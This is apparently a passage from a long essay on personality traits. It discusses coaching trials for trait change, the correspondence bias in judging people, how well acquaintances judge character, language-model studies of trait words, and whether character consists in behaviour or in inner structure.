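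The control group's wait was short, so the comparison covers only the first month. Only 36 percent of those who filled in the first questionnaire also completed the one at the end of the coaching, and they were more conscientious than those who dropped out. People the app wasn't helping may have been more likely to give up on it. Elsewhere, according to *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions*, effects tend to be small and to vary between studies.

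Wanting to change one's personality is apparently not enough to change it. *Volitional personality trait change* reports two randomised interventions, only one of which worked. That one taught people to make if-then plans, such as "If I sit next to a stranger at lunch, then I will ask where they work." Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) tested whether acting in line with a trait predicts change in it by offering participants weekly challenges for 15 weeks. The people who changed were those who carried out the new behaviours.

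### Did the whole trait move?

Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, took the 552 people who had finished the smartphone programme and asked which parts of each trait had changed. Among the 110 who wanted to be more extraverted, the self-reported changes, in standard deviations, were:

| Facet of extraversion | End of coaching | Three months later |
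|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Assertiveness | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Energy | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Only the changes in sociability were significant. The pattern for conscientiousness was similar, with gains in productiveness (0.64) and organisation (0.42) but none in responsibility. The third group wanted to be less neurotic, and all three facets of neuroticism fell, anxiety the most.

If coaching had raised one inner variable, each facet should have risen in proportion to its loading. Even if assertiveness loaded only half as strongly as sociability, it should have risen by about 0.45. The realist can reply that the coaching changed a narrower characteristic and not extraversion. That is possible, but then the realist can no longer claim that these people became more extraverted in the realist's sense. Neuroticism fits the realist's prediction better.

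The gain in sociability seems hardly to have spread, but this is not strong evidence against the network view, because the simple model predicts only a modest spread. If the three facets raise one another with weights of .2, holding sociability up by 0.89 lifts each of the other two by about 0.22. The observed gains were 0.12 to 0.20. We might see the same gains if nothing spread and people rated themselves a little more generously, so the result doesn't strongly support the network view either. The app also aimed at extraversion as a whole, and participants may have worked hardest on sociability, where they had started furthest behind. A better test would train one behaviour and track the others for a year or more.

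The reports from friends and relatives are harder to fit to any theory. They saw no significant change in sociability, the facet in which participants thought they had changed most. By the last follow-up they saw a gain of 0.40 in assertiveness, which the participants had not reported. But observers answered for only 54 people in this group at that point, on a shorter questionnaire, and one significant result among several may be luck. Still, if Bob says that he has become much more sociable and his sister can't see it, anyone who holds the descriptive view has to decide whose report counts. Buss and Craik would want a count of his conversations to decide this.

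A better questionnaire score does not always mean that changes in behaviour produced it. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) gave 165 adults aged 19 to 78 eight weekly training sessions. Each week participants rated how they had recently felt and behaved. They also took a reaction-time test of how readily they associated themselves with a characteristic, which is harder to slant than a questionnaire. Weekly ratings and self-descriptions improved for both emotional stability and extraversion, but the reaction-time measure improved only for extraversion. If new behaviour gradually builds a new trait, the people whose weekly ratings changed most should also have changed most in how they described themselves. This was true for emotional stability but not for extraversion. However, the study could have missed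 a weak link because its sample was small, and this analysis did not use the waiting-list group.

### What Five-Factor Theory can reply

McCrae and Costa can explain the coaching trials by classing a new readiness to chat, a tidier desk or a finished essay as a characteristic adaptation. The uneven results fit their view, since they would expect practice to change the habits people practised but not the tendency behind their other habits.

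This answer weakens the theory's own evidence that basic tendencies are stable and heritable, because that evidence comes from questionnaires of the same kind. If a rise on such a questionnaire after coaching shows only a changed habit, then a steady score over twenty years may show only steady habits. The theory would also become impossible to refute if its defenders classed every change that follows experience as an adaptation. They can avoid this by predicting that people will drift back once the coaching stops. So far people have not, and self-reported sociability was slightly higher three months after the coaching than at the end of it. But three months is short, and a trial would have to follow people for years, through a new job or a move to another town, to settle much. For now, the claim that experience leaves traits untouched looks doubtful. There is some evidence that coaching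 can shift the whole of a broad trait for neuroticism, but rather little for extraversion.

### Has a retrained habit changed the person?

Carl used to shout at his colleagues. On a course he learned to leave the room when he feels his temper rising, and he has not shouted at work for a year. If we judged his temper by counting his angry acts, we would conclude that he is no longer bad-tempered. But Carl says that he is as angry as ever and has only got better at leaving the room.

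A trait covers thoughts and feelings as well as actions, and only Carl's actions have changed. How much this matters depends on the trait. A man who is never late is punctual, even if he needs three alarms. But if a man has trained himself to ask about people's children and is bored by the answers, he is polite, though most of us would hesitate to call him warm.

Some of the patients in the paroxetine trial were in a position like Carl's. Patients who responded to the drug were less likely to relapse if their neuroticism had fallen further, but among those who responded to cognitive therapy, the size of the fall made no detectable difference. According to Penn Today's *Antidepressants May Change Personality, Leading to Reduced Depression, Says Penn Collaboration*, lasting benefit after therapy was associated with continuing to apply its methods. These patients seem to have acquired a skill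 that kept them well, whatever happened to their neuroticism.

A new habit can also change what a person feels. If Carl stops shouting, his colleagues may stop hiding mistakes from him, and he may then have less to be angry about. Network theory predicts such effects, and if they occur, there is little reason left to ask whether he has "really" changed.

Wright and colleagues suggest that many people instead describe successful change as uncovering who they were all along. Carl's wife may say that he was always a gentle man and that the shouting was the job. She could be right, but she could say the same after any improvement. Her claim therefore tells us little without evidence, such as his patience with their children in the years when he was shouting at work. It would also help to know how he behaves now when a waiter spills soup on him and he can't leave the room.

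## How far can everyday judgements of character be trusted?

Carl's wife calls him gentle, and some of his colleagues call him bad-tempered. Nearly all character judgements are based, like these, on what people have seen someone do. Researchers depend on such judgements too, because personality questionnaires ask people to judge themselves or someone they know. If people are bad at judging character, much of the evidence about traits is also in doubt.

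Everyday judgements of character are open to doubt partly because people may read character into conduct that the circumstances explain. Their ratings may also reflect the meanings of trait words more than the people being rated.

### The assigned essay

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students a short essay either defending or attacking Fidel Castro's Cuba and told them that another student had written it in a politics exam. They also saw the exam question, which either let the writer pick a side or told him which side to argue. The readers then estimated the writer's true opinion by predicting how far he would agree with ten statements. Scores could range from 10 (extreme opponent of Castro) to 70 (extreme supporter). The readers' own opinions averaged 32.

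In a second experiment the text was the opening speech for a college debate, and the team's adviser had either assigned the side or left the choice to the speaker. The average estimates were:

| | Writer chose the side | Writer had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exam essay for Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Exam essay against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech for Castro | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Debate speech against Castro | 22.9 | 23.7 |

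Readers made some allowance for the assignment. But if the assignment had fully explained what the writer wrote, the estimates in the right-hand column should not have depended on which side he argued, and they differed by 21 points for the essays and nearly 18 for the speeches.

Jones and Harris wondered whether the readers had missed the instructions. But in the debate experiment, readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers had first written an assigned speech themselves, which made no systematic difference to their estimates of the speaker's views. In a third experiment, listeners heard tape-recorded speeches for or against racial segregation and knew that the speaker had received a list of ready-made arguments. They still attributed more segregationist views to people who had spoken for segregation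 under instructions than to people who had spoken against it.

Readers disagreed more than the averages suggest. Estimates for the assigned pro-Castro essay were about three times as spread out as those in any other group. Apparently some readers took the essay at face value, while others ignored it almost entirely.

### Why people overlook the situation

Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, define the bias as a tendency to infer a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain, and compare it to concluding that a balloon contains helium because it rises on a windy day. By then, researchers had replicated the essay result dozens of times and found similar errors elsewhere. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, some people wrote difficult quiz questions and others tried to answer them. Observers rated the questioners as more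 intelligent, although the roles were arbitrary and anyone can ask hard questions about subjects they know.

Gilbert and Malone thought that nobody had found a single accepted explanation because the bias has several causes. They describe four: lack of awareness, unrealistic expectations, inflated categorisations and incomplete corrections. Suppose a guest arrives late at Alice's hotel, finds the night receptionist curt, and decides that she is a rude person. Each cause could lead him there:

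- He does not know that she is at the end of a double shift.
- He knows about the shift but underestimates how curt most people would be after sixteen hours at a desk.
- He expects a tired person to be irritable, so he hears a neutral "Sign here, please" as a snarl.
- He thinks "What a rude woman" at once and remembers the shift only afterwards, when he is too busy with his luggage to revise his opinion enough.

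Telling him about the double shift would help only with the first of these, and might make the third worse.

Psychologists also used to teach that people explain other people's conduct by character and their own by circumstances. For example, someone might put a guest's rudeness down to character but their own to tiredness. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe recall that in 1982 one psychologist called this actor-observer asymmetry "firmly established". Malle later combined 173 studies from 113 articles and found an average difference of between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method, so there was practically no general asymmetry. It sometimes appeared when people explained unpleasant events, and in other conditions it was reversed.

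This finding does not refute the essay experiments. The asymmetry is a difference between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain other people's, and someone could overrate the influence of character in both cases. Malle's analysis also was not meant to cover inferences like those of Jones and Harris's readers. According to its supplement, *Candidate Articles Excluded from Meta-Analysis*, he left out nine articles because they measured inferences about traits or attitudes.

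### Could the readers have been reasonable?

Calling the readers' inference an error assumes that an assigned essay tells us nothing about its writer. That is true only if the teacher assigned sides regardless of the students' opinions, and if the assignment affected everyone's writing in the same way whatever they believed. Readers may doubt the second condition, because a student who loathes Castro might defend him half-heartedly, so a wholehearted defence is some evidence of sympathy.

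Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, turned this reasoning into a model. Opinions and essays lie on a scale from −4 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly for). A writer with opinion *a*, asked to argue for position *p*, will on average write an essay at

*a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*

where *s* is the strength of the pressure, from 0 for a free choice to 1 for irresistible orders. At *s* = .5, an opponent at −3 whom the teacher tells to argue for +3 will aim for 0, while a mild supporter at +1 will aim for 2.

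Suppose the reader believes that opinions follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that essays typically miss their target by 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives these best estimates of the writer's opinion:

| Position of the essay | Writer chose the side | Writer had orders (*s* = .5) |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
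| −3 | −2.0 | −1.4 |

A reader who ignored an assigned essay would guess −1 in both cases. On these assumptions that would be a mistake, because the essay still carries some information. Orders narrow the gap between the two estimates without closing it, as Jones and Harris found. The gap disappears only at *s* = 1.

Some of Jones and Harris's other readers seem to have reasoned this way about a speech that balanced arguments for and against Castro. They rated the speaker as less pro-Castro when he was supposed to defend Castro (33) than when he was supposed to attack him (about 40), apparently because they asked what sort of person would carry out those instructions so feebly.

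Jennings also asked 127 students to judge an essay written under orders, and the model closely reproduced their average estimates with *s* set to .75. But he found that value by trying several and choosing one that fitted. The evidence would be stronger if the students had stated how much pressure they thought the writer was under.

People can reason consistently and still be wrong about an essay's writer. Jennings cites experiments in which participants wrote essays under orders, and readers' estimates of the writers' opinions were closer to the essays than to the opinions the writers reported. The readers' logic may have been sound, but they probably underestimated how readily people comply, an error Gilbert and Malone call "unrealistic expectations". If so, the readers' mistake lay in their beliefs about people in general, which should be easier to correct than a faulty way of thinking.

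### Judging people one knows

The readers in these experiments had one piece of writing by a stranger. Friends and colleagues usually know much more about the person they are judging, but psychologists long neglected the question of how well they use that knowledge. According to W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, many researchers deliberately avoided the question for about 30 years, until the mid-1980s.

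David Funder's realistic accuracy model, published in 1995, treats an accurate judgement as the result of four steps. Nora went back for a colleague when the office caught fire. For someone to judge correctly from this that she is brave:

1. Nora must do something relevant to bravery, which she had no opportunity to do before the fire.
2. The act must be available to the judge. Her sister abroad could not have seen it.
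3. The judge must detect it. Tom was running for the stairs and may not have noticed.
4. The judge must use it correctly, which means asking whether Nora knew how dangerous the fire was.

Funder multiplies the steps together, so a judgement fails if any one of them fails. Even if each of the four steps is 80 percent successful, the result is .8 × .8 × .8 × .8, or about .41. The model may also explain why some traits are easier to judge than others. Talkativeness is easy for others to observe, whereas a worrier can keep her worries to herself. In the essay experiments, judgements fail mainly at the first step, because an assigned essay is barely relevant to the writer's opinions.

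In *Getting to know you*, the philosopher Evan Westra answers sceptics about everyday judgements of character. He argues that the famous errors come from poor conditions, in which people judge a stranger from a face, a single sentence or one constrained act. These errors don't show that judgement is unreliable in better conditions, just as failing to see in the dark doesn't show that eyesight is unreliable in daylight. He also argues that judgements improve as people get to know each other.

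One test is whether people who know the same person agree. The largest review of such studies, by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones in 2010, combined 263 samples with more than 44,000 people. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* gives its average correlations between two observers as .40 for agreeableness and .44 for conscientiousness. These are far from perfect, but by the formula used earlier for panels of judges, the average of five observers' ratings of conscientiousness would have a reliability of about .80. The paper also gives correlations of .71 and .82 between observers' ratings and people's ratings of themselves. These figures are so much higher that they probably include a correction for measurement error.

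The honesty-humility factor of HEXACO is closer to what people ordinarily mean by moral character. When students who knew each other well rated one another on it, their ratings correlated with self-ratings at .52 to .54. In more varied groups, the correlations were .43 to .50. Agreement tended to be closer among people who knew each other better.

In another study Westra describes, by Helzer and colleagues, agreement on single virtues was lower, from .15 to .42, but agreement on the order of a person's strengths and weaknesses was much higher, from .66 to .73. We should be careful with the higher figures, because if nearly everyone is kinder than they are temperate, two observers who assume this will agree about the profile of someone they hardly know. Researchers can correct for this by first removing the average person's profile from the data.

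People can agree about someone's character and all be wrong, so a better test of their ratings is whether they predict what the person does. Connelly and Ones found that observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings did. They also found that seeing someone often mattered less than being close to them, and that closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability. In a study Westra cites, observers' ratings of honesty-humility predicted how fairly people behaved in the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say.

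These results also help Westra answer the objection that observers agree only because they share stereotypes, for example that women are kind and men are brave. Shared stereotypes would not explain why agreement grows with acquaintance, and they would poorly predict how a particular person divides money. The argument from prediction is the stronger of the two, because people who know Alice well may agree only because they all see her behind the same reception desk, or because she has told them all that she is shy.

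### Agreement without virtue

The philosopher Christian Miller thinks that traditional virtues and vices exist but are rare, and that most people have "mixed traits". Someone might help reliably when she feels guilty but not when she fears embarrassment. Ordinary language has no word for such a trait, so one acquaintance wrongly calls her kind and another wrongly calls her selfish.

Westra replies that if Miller were right, acquaintances should disagree widely about who is kind or honest, as doctors would if they diagnosed a new virus using the names of two old ones. They disagree much less than that. But the correlations show only that people agree about who is more honest than whom. Two friends may agree that Tom is more honest than Bob even if neither man meets the ordinary standard for honesty, so their agreement alone cannot show that Tom is honest.

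Westra's other reply concerns the standard itself. Miller's evidence comes mostly from experiments in which a stranger needs help or a charity wants a donation. Westra argues that when people call someone compassionate, they are mainly thinking of how she treats people she knows, such as whether she drives a friend to the airport or comforts a sad colleague. People spend about 60 percent of their social time with 15 others, so these relationships are where they see one another's compassion and where it matters to them. He predicts that people help acquaintances much more often than they help strangers in experiments, but admits that testing this would require measuring compassion in daily life.

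If he is right, ordinary judgements of compassion are more reliable than Miller thinks but also narrower than they sound. A friend who hears that a woman is compassionate may learn what to expect from her, but a refugee who hears the same may learn very little. Westra's defence also gives little support to some of the judgements with the most serious consequences. Interview panels and juries are closer to the position of Jones and Harris's readers than to that of old friends, because a panel has an hour with a candidate on her best behaviour and a jury may have only a few days with a defendant who barely speaks.

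### Do ratings describe people or words?

In the 1970s the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed that personality ratings partly reflect the language people use to make them. Suppose a former colleague of Beth's remembers that she talked a lot, and a questionnaire asks whether Beth is assertive. The colleague can't recall an example, but "talkative" and "assertive" seem to go together, so she rates Beth as assertive. If thousands of raters fill gaps in this way, talkativeness and assertiveness will correlate in the data even if they are unrelated in people's behaviour. Factor analysis would then find a dimension of "extraversion" that came from the meanings of the words.

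To test this idea, Shweder and D'Andrade compared the correlations between acts that observers recorded as they happened, the correlations between ratings that people made later from memory, and the similarity in meaning between the words used to describe behaviour. They argued that the pattern in the ratings was closer to the pattern in the meanings than to the pattern in the recorded acts. But a short record of conduct is unreliable, so recorded acts could correlate weakly even if the traits behind them were real.

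Researchers can now use language models to study the meanings of trait words on a much larger scale. These programs are trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and they learn to represent each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings. A researcher can correlate the embeddings of "talkative" and "assertive" as she would correlate people's ratings, and then apply factor analysis, without needing anyone to rate a person.

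Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, compared personality factors derived from a language model with those derived from people's ratings of themselves and others, using the same 435 trait words for both. They put each word into a sentence about the speaker's personality that also contained two blanks, and extracted factors from the numbers the model produced for the blanks. They measured the match with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have exactly the same pattern. The coefficients for the first three factors were .89, .79 and .79.

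By a common rule of thumb, values from .85 to .94 show fair similarity, and only the first factor reached that level. The result is still notable because the program had no direct contact with people. The match held up across language models and with lists of up to 18,000 words, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

Later studies have applied the method to whole questionnaire items. *Semantic analysis of test items through large language model embeddings* (Milano, Luongo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the meaning of personality test items predicts which factor each one is supposed to belong to. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) examines a questionnaire about values such as independence and security. The text of its 57 items accounted for 55 percent of the variation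 in how closely the values were related in data from people in 49 countries.

Pellert and colleagues first had to solve a problem that had troubled earlier studies. "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless" should correlate negatively, but embeddings treat them as similar because both are short statements about the speaker on the same subject. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of all the items, which removed much of what the sentences had in common and made the contrasts clearer.

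Results were weaker in *Natural Language Semantics Encode Key Dimensions of Psychopathology*, where similarity of wording between questions correlated with the associations between people's answers at .28, .26 and .57 in three questionnaires about mental disorder. Squaring these correlations shows that wording accounted for only about 8, 7 and 32 percent of the variation in those associations.

The traits that researchers find in text appear to depend on the method they use. In the preprint *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) sorted 2,818 trait adjectives into six groups by meaning. The groups did not resemble the Big Five, and the most cohesive one contained insults such as "unlovable" and "incompetent". When they sorted 300 questionnaire items instead, four of the five dimensions appeared, but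 not extraversion, which is one of the traits that other studies recover best. Their method put each word or item in a single group, whereas factor analysis lets a word load on several dimensions, and this may explain part of the difference from other studies.

### Thunder and lightning

A language model would treat "thunder" and "lightning" as closely related because the words often occur together in books, and they do so because thunder and lightning occur together in storms. In the same way, if talkative people really are often assertive, writers will describe them as both, and the pattern will turn up in the text. Finding the pattern in text therefore does not show that traits are fictions. Cutler and Condon do not see their result as a threat to trait research. The dictionary route to the Big Five rested on the idea that language records the important differences between people, so its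 supporters would expect text and ratings to match.

The match is therefore compatible with both views, since language may have distorted the ratings or real people may have shaped the language. To decide between them, we need evidence that word meanings alone could not supply. A language model might work out from text that party-goers tend to be talkative, but not whether Alice is one of them. Meaning can explain why answers to two items go together, but not why Alice scores 4.7 and Bob much lower, why two of her friends independently give her high ratings, or why a person's ratings predict how that person divides money. It also can't explain why genetic variants associated with calling oneself anxious are associated with seeming anxious to others.

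Neuroticism is one of the two traits that language models recover worst from text, yet it has the best genetic evidence for a broad common factor. We would not expect this if questionnaires reflected only the meanings of words. The comparison is rough, because the models may have missed structure that is in the text, but it suggests that answers about worry and low mood reflect more than vocabulary.

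The findings weaken one argument for hidden causes, because some of the correlation between items that latent-variable realists cite as evidence comes from the items' wording. The same caution applies to the links in a network of questionnaire answers. We should expect wording to matter most when raters know least about the person, because they have to guess more. Similarities in word meaning should therefore affect strangers' ratings more than friends' ratings.

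### What happened, what usually happens, and what people say

The word "trait" can refer to what Alice does, to what people think of her or to the score on a form, and arguments about accuracy often slide from one to another. The psychologist Sergei Shchebetenko, in *Personality Reported*, a 2026 preprint that has not been through peer review, proposes keeping four things apart:

| Term | Example |
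|---|---|
| Behavioural episode | Alice talks to the man beside her on the train. |
| Dispositional regularity | She talks to strangers on most journeys, year after year. |
| Personality attribution | Her sister thinks of her as extraverted. |
| Personality report | Her sister circles 5 on a questionnaire. |

Alice's conduct, her sister's opinion of her and the rating her sister gives her can each change without the others. Alice might stop talking to strangers a year before her sister notices. Her sister might give her a lower rating next time because she has just met someone even more outgoing. Shchebetenko thinks reports still have some value, since people's attributions probably rest at least partly on real conduct. Research could show how closely the two match, but not by comparing one report with another.

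This affects some of the best evidence that people are consistent. Fleeson's studies found stable weekly averages, but most of these came from people rating their own behaviour. Shchebetenko counts "I was talkative today" as an attribution about a particular occasion. A stable average of such ratings shows that people keep describing themselves in the same way, but he thinks it leaves open whether their behaviour is equally stable. To find out, researchers would need records that don't use trait words, such as how often someone speaks, how long they take to reply or how much they move about.

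Such records suit some traits better than others. A recorder can count Alice's conversations but not acts of compassion. Shchebetenko allows that an observer can classify carrying someone's bag as an act of help without judging the helper's character, and that calling the helper compassionate is a further step. But with traits like compassion or generosity, we mostly want to know whether that further step is justified. Counting donations would not let us tell a generous person from the candidate who gives only before elections.

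Shchebetenko also suggests that an established opinion of someone influences how people interpret what that person does next, and that most single occasions do little to change it. His paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and presents no new data. The hypothesis would explain why Carl's reputation at work might outlast his shouting. When he leaves a meeting to calm down, a colleague who has thought him bad-tempered for ten years may think he is storming out, while a new colleague watching the same exit thinks he is going to get some air.

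## If we recognise character by behaviour, does character consist in behaviour?

The two colleagues who see Carl leave the meeting disagree about his temper, but they would probably agree on how to find out who is right. They could watch him in other meetings, talk to people who work with him every day, or ask him how he felt. Neither would think of scanning his brain. This looks like a clue to what a temper is. In steps, the argument from practice goes like this:

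1. People ascribe traits, argue about them and correct their mistakes by considering what someone does and says, without looking inside the head.
2. Whatever settles a question about character is what character consists in.
3. So character consists in how people tend to behave.

The conclusion is about tendencies because a record of past acts does not settle these questions either. Suppose Carl's colleagues learn that he shouted only while taking steroid tablets, which can make people irritable. Many would stop calling him bad-tempered, although he did everything they remember, because they would no longer think he would have shouted without the tablets.

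If the argument works, it supports the dispositional criterion, under which two beings have the same character if they would behave alike in the same circumstances, whatever is inside them.

### Water, polio and poison

Premise 2 fails as a general rule, because the features by which we recognise a thing need not be what it consists in. People recognised water by its look and taste for thousands of years before anyone knew any chemistry, yet water is H₂O. A clear, tasteless liquid made of something else would not be water, even if nobody could tell the difference by drinking it.

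The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Brains and Behavior* (1965), made the same point about diseases. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms. After researchers found the virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus did not have polio. Putnam argued that the word "polio" had not changed its meaning. Some doctors had said before the discovery that a virus caused polio, and he thought they were right. They would have been wrong if "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, since some people had the symptoms without the virus. He proposed that the name of a disease means whatever normally produces certain symptoms, and that researchers have to find out whether this is one cause or several.

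Latent-variable realists think of extraversion as whatever normally produces a liking for parties and ease with strangers. If ordinary trait words also name an underlying cause, as "polio" does, then behaviour is only a symptom of character, and someone could show all the behaviour without having the trait.

The word "poisonous" works differently from "water". It means roughly "tending to cause death when swallowed", which is one of the dispositions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Arsenic and cyanide kill in different ways, but nobody concluded that one of them was not really a poison. If "brave" is like "poisonous", inner structure explains why Nora is brave but does not determine whether she is. The example of water shows that the argument from practice is not a proof, but we still have to find out whether "brave" is more like "water" or "poisonous".

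### The structure behind a disposition

Philosophers call the inner structure that gives a thing its disposition the categorical basis. For the brittleness of glass, this is the way the molecules bond. Ryle's "inference tickets" do not refer to any such structure. *The Dispositional Essentialist View* (2016) takes the opposite position, that a disposition is a real property a thing has even if the thing never shows it.

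Alston took a position between these two. He thought that to call someone sociable is to claim that they often take up chances for company and that something fairly stable in their constitution is responsible, without specifying what. This fits how Carl's colleagues react to the news about the steroids. They withdraw "bad-tempered" because the steroids, rather than anything stable in Carl, were responsible for the shouting. But Alston's "something" could be almost anything. Alice might be sociable because she responds strongly to rewards, and Beth because she dreads empty evenings.

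The philosopher David Armstrong identified a disposition with its categorical basis. On his view, Alice's extraversion is a state of her brain. This makes it easy to see how a trait can cause conduct, since brain states do. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argued that every disposition must have a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from this basis, and that it causes nothing itself.

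A common argument for the second thesis is that different structures can give things the same disposition. A pane of glass and a dry biscuit are both brittle. If brittleness were identical to the structure of the glass and also to that of the biscuit, the two structures would be identical, and they are not. The third thesis then seems to follow, because the bonding is enough to explain why the glass breaks, and a separate property of brittleness would add nothing to the explanation. Someone who agrees with Armstrong can answer that we should identify dispositions with structures one object at a time, so that this pane's brittleness is its bonding and that biscuit's brittleness is a different structure.

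This dispute affects whether "because she is extraverted" names a cause more than it affects who counts as extraverted. Both sides would judge whether a pane is brittle by whether it would break, and Armstrong would identify the brittleness with whichever structure makes the pane break. Someone can therefore hold that Alice's extraversion is a state of her brain and also accept that a being with a very different brain might be just as extraverted.

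### Pain that nobody shows

In 1965 Putnam argued mainly against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that we can translate every statement about the mind into statements about what people do or would do. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every sign of pain. They never wince, scream or clench their fists, though they may mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who have given up even talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may still think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. If the story makes sense, people can be in pain without any outward sign of it, so the fact that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour.

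A behaviourist may object that nobody could distinguish these people from people who feel nothing. Putnam replied that we might examine their brains. A pattern of electrical activity that accompanies pain in us would be weak evidence, because their brains might work differently. But if scientists could decode certain human brain waves into unspoken thoughts, and the same method turned these people's brain waves into coherent English complaints about pain, it would be reasonable to conclude that they are in pain, because waves that decode into English could not have just any cause. Putnam accepted that later discoveries might overturn this conclusion, such as a second kind of wave that decoded into gloating about having fooled us with the first.

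Unlike pain, however, many traits are not feelings. By Alston's test, it would be a contradiction to call someone very sociable if they hardly ever seek company, so Putnam's story has no close counterpart for sociability. It does have one for a bad temper, since Carl may be furious and still walk quietly out of the room.

Putnam's super-spartans are a good reason to reject any account of character based only on outward acts, but a weaker reason to think that character consists in brain structure. The scientists in his story examine people's brains to learn what those people would tell them if they were frank. We normally learn the same kind of thing about Carl by asking him.

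### Character as a profile of tendencies

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that valuing one's marriage or loving baseball mainly consists in having the tendencies that ordinary people regard as typical of that attitude. These include tendencies to think and feel as well as to act, so his view allows for hidden feelings. He criticises both behaviourists and Ryle for giving outward behaviour a privileged role.

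Schwitzgebel models these attitudes on personality traits. He thinks that being extraverted consists in matching the typical profile of an extravert closely enough, and that there is no further fact about whether someone is an extravert. The tendencies in the profile hold only if other things are equal, so Alice can be extraverted and stay silent when she has lost her voice. He calls this account superficial because it identifies the trait with a pattern in what people can recognise from everyday life. A deep account would identify it with whatever underlies the pattern.

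Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes a hot-tempered person as someone who gets angry at small provocations, feels and expresses frustration quickly, and takes a long time to cool off after a fight. Carl now fits only part of this description. When asked whether someone in a mixed case like Carl's has the trait, Schwitzgebel answers "kind of". Once we have described what makes Carl angry and what he does about it, there is nothing more to discover about whether he is hot-tempered underneath.

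He argues for treating belief in the same way by imagining someone whose inner structure doesn't match her outward tendencies. Suppose a future scanner finds in a woman called Andi whatever brain structure a deep theory identifies with believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. But Andi says that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. Few people would say she had believed all along that they were six feet tall. In another of his examples, visitors from a distant star trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan to get more molybdenum and feel pleased when they succeed. We would say that they value molybdenum more than gold, even if we knew nothing about what is in their heads.

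We can run the same test on bravery. Suppose neuroscientists discover a brain circuit that is unusually active in nearly all brave people. Tom's is unusually active, but he panics at every alarm and wants only to get away. Nora's is not, but she goes back to help people. Most of us would conclude that the circuit is an imperfect sign of bravery, not that Tom is brave and Nora is not. Doctors reasoned differently about polio, and concluded that patients who had the symptoms but not the virus did not have the disease.

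The comparison with diseases still has some force. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023) objected that we can think dolphins are fish and then discover a deeper feature that makes them mammals. Schwitzgebel answered that people could have kept calling whales fish, and that they do keep everyday categories of fruit and butterflies that don't match those of biology. He thinks we should classify in whatever way serves what we care about, and that what we care about with attitudes is how someone is inclined to act, think and feel.

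This is a sensible way to choose a definition, but it does not show that trait words already have that meaning. Schwitzgebel says little to defend his view of traits, because he uses them as a familiar case to make his view of belief easier to accept. What we care about also varies. Someone choosing a flatmate wants to know how the person will behave, while a psychiatrist choosing a drug may want to know what makes the person behave that way. Schwitzgebel allows that having both kinds of account of the same thing might be useful.

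### Do people think of traits as essences?

Philosophers' verdicts on invented cases are only a rough guide to how everyone else uses trait words. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people attribute inner essences to one another. Haslam and Whelan's *Human Natures* (2008) defines psychological essentialism as the belief that members of a category share deep-seated properties that determine their identity. According to *Childhood essentialism* (2025), young children already have such beliefs. Essentialism encourages people to look past misleading appearances for hidden structure, as the doctors did with polio, but it can also lead to stereotyping.

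People apparently think about personality in this way too. In *Essentialist beliefs about personality and their implications* (Haslam, Bastian and Bissett, 2004), participants judged some characteristics to be more biologically based, harder to change and more deeply inherent in the person than others. In one of the two studies, they saw characteristics as more essence-like if they also saw them as desirable, common and emotional. In *Psychological essentialism and stereotype endorsement*, Bastian and Haslam (2006) found that people who think human attributes cannot change also tend to hold other essentialist beliefs, such as that these attributes have a biological basis. Christy and two colleagues have examined whether essentialism also explains the belief in an unchanging "true self", which Carl's wife seems to share when she says that he was always a gentle man.

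These findings make it hard to claim that ordinary people care only about conduct. But believing that shyness has a biological basis is different from believing that shyness consists in that basis. A glazier thinks that something in the glass makes it brittle, but he would still call a pane brittle if its structure turned out to be unusual. To test whether people use "shy" as they use "water", researchers would have to ask about someone who has the biology of shy people but has never felt or acted shy. The answers may vary between trait words, since people essentialise some characteristics much more than others.

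If people do mean to refer to an essence, there may not be one. The genetic evidence suggests thousands of small influences on each broad trait, and brain scans have not found a single structure behind any such trait. On Putnam's account of disease names, "extraverted" could still refer to several different conditions. But they would then all count as extraversion mainly because of the conduct they produce, which is close to Schwitzgebel's view.

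### A kind man who despises everyone

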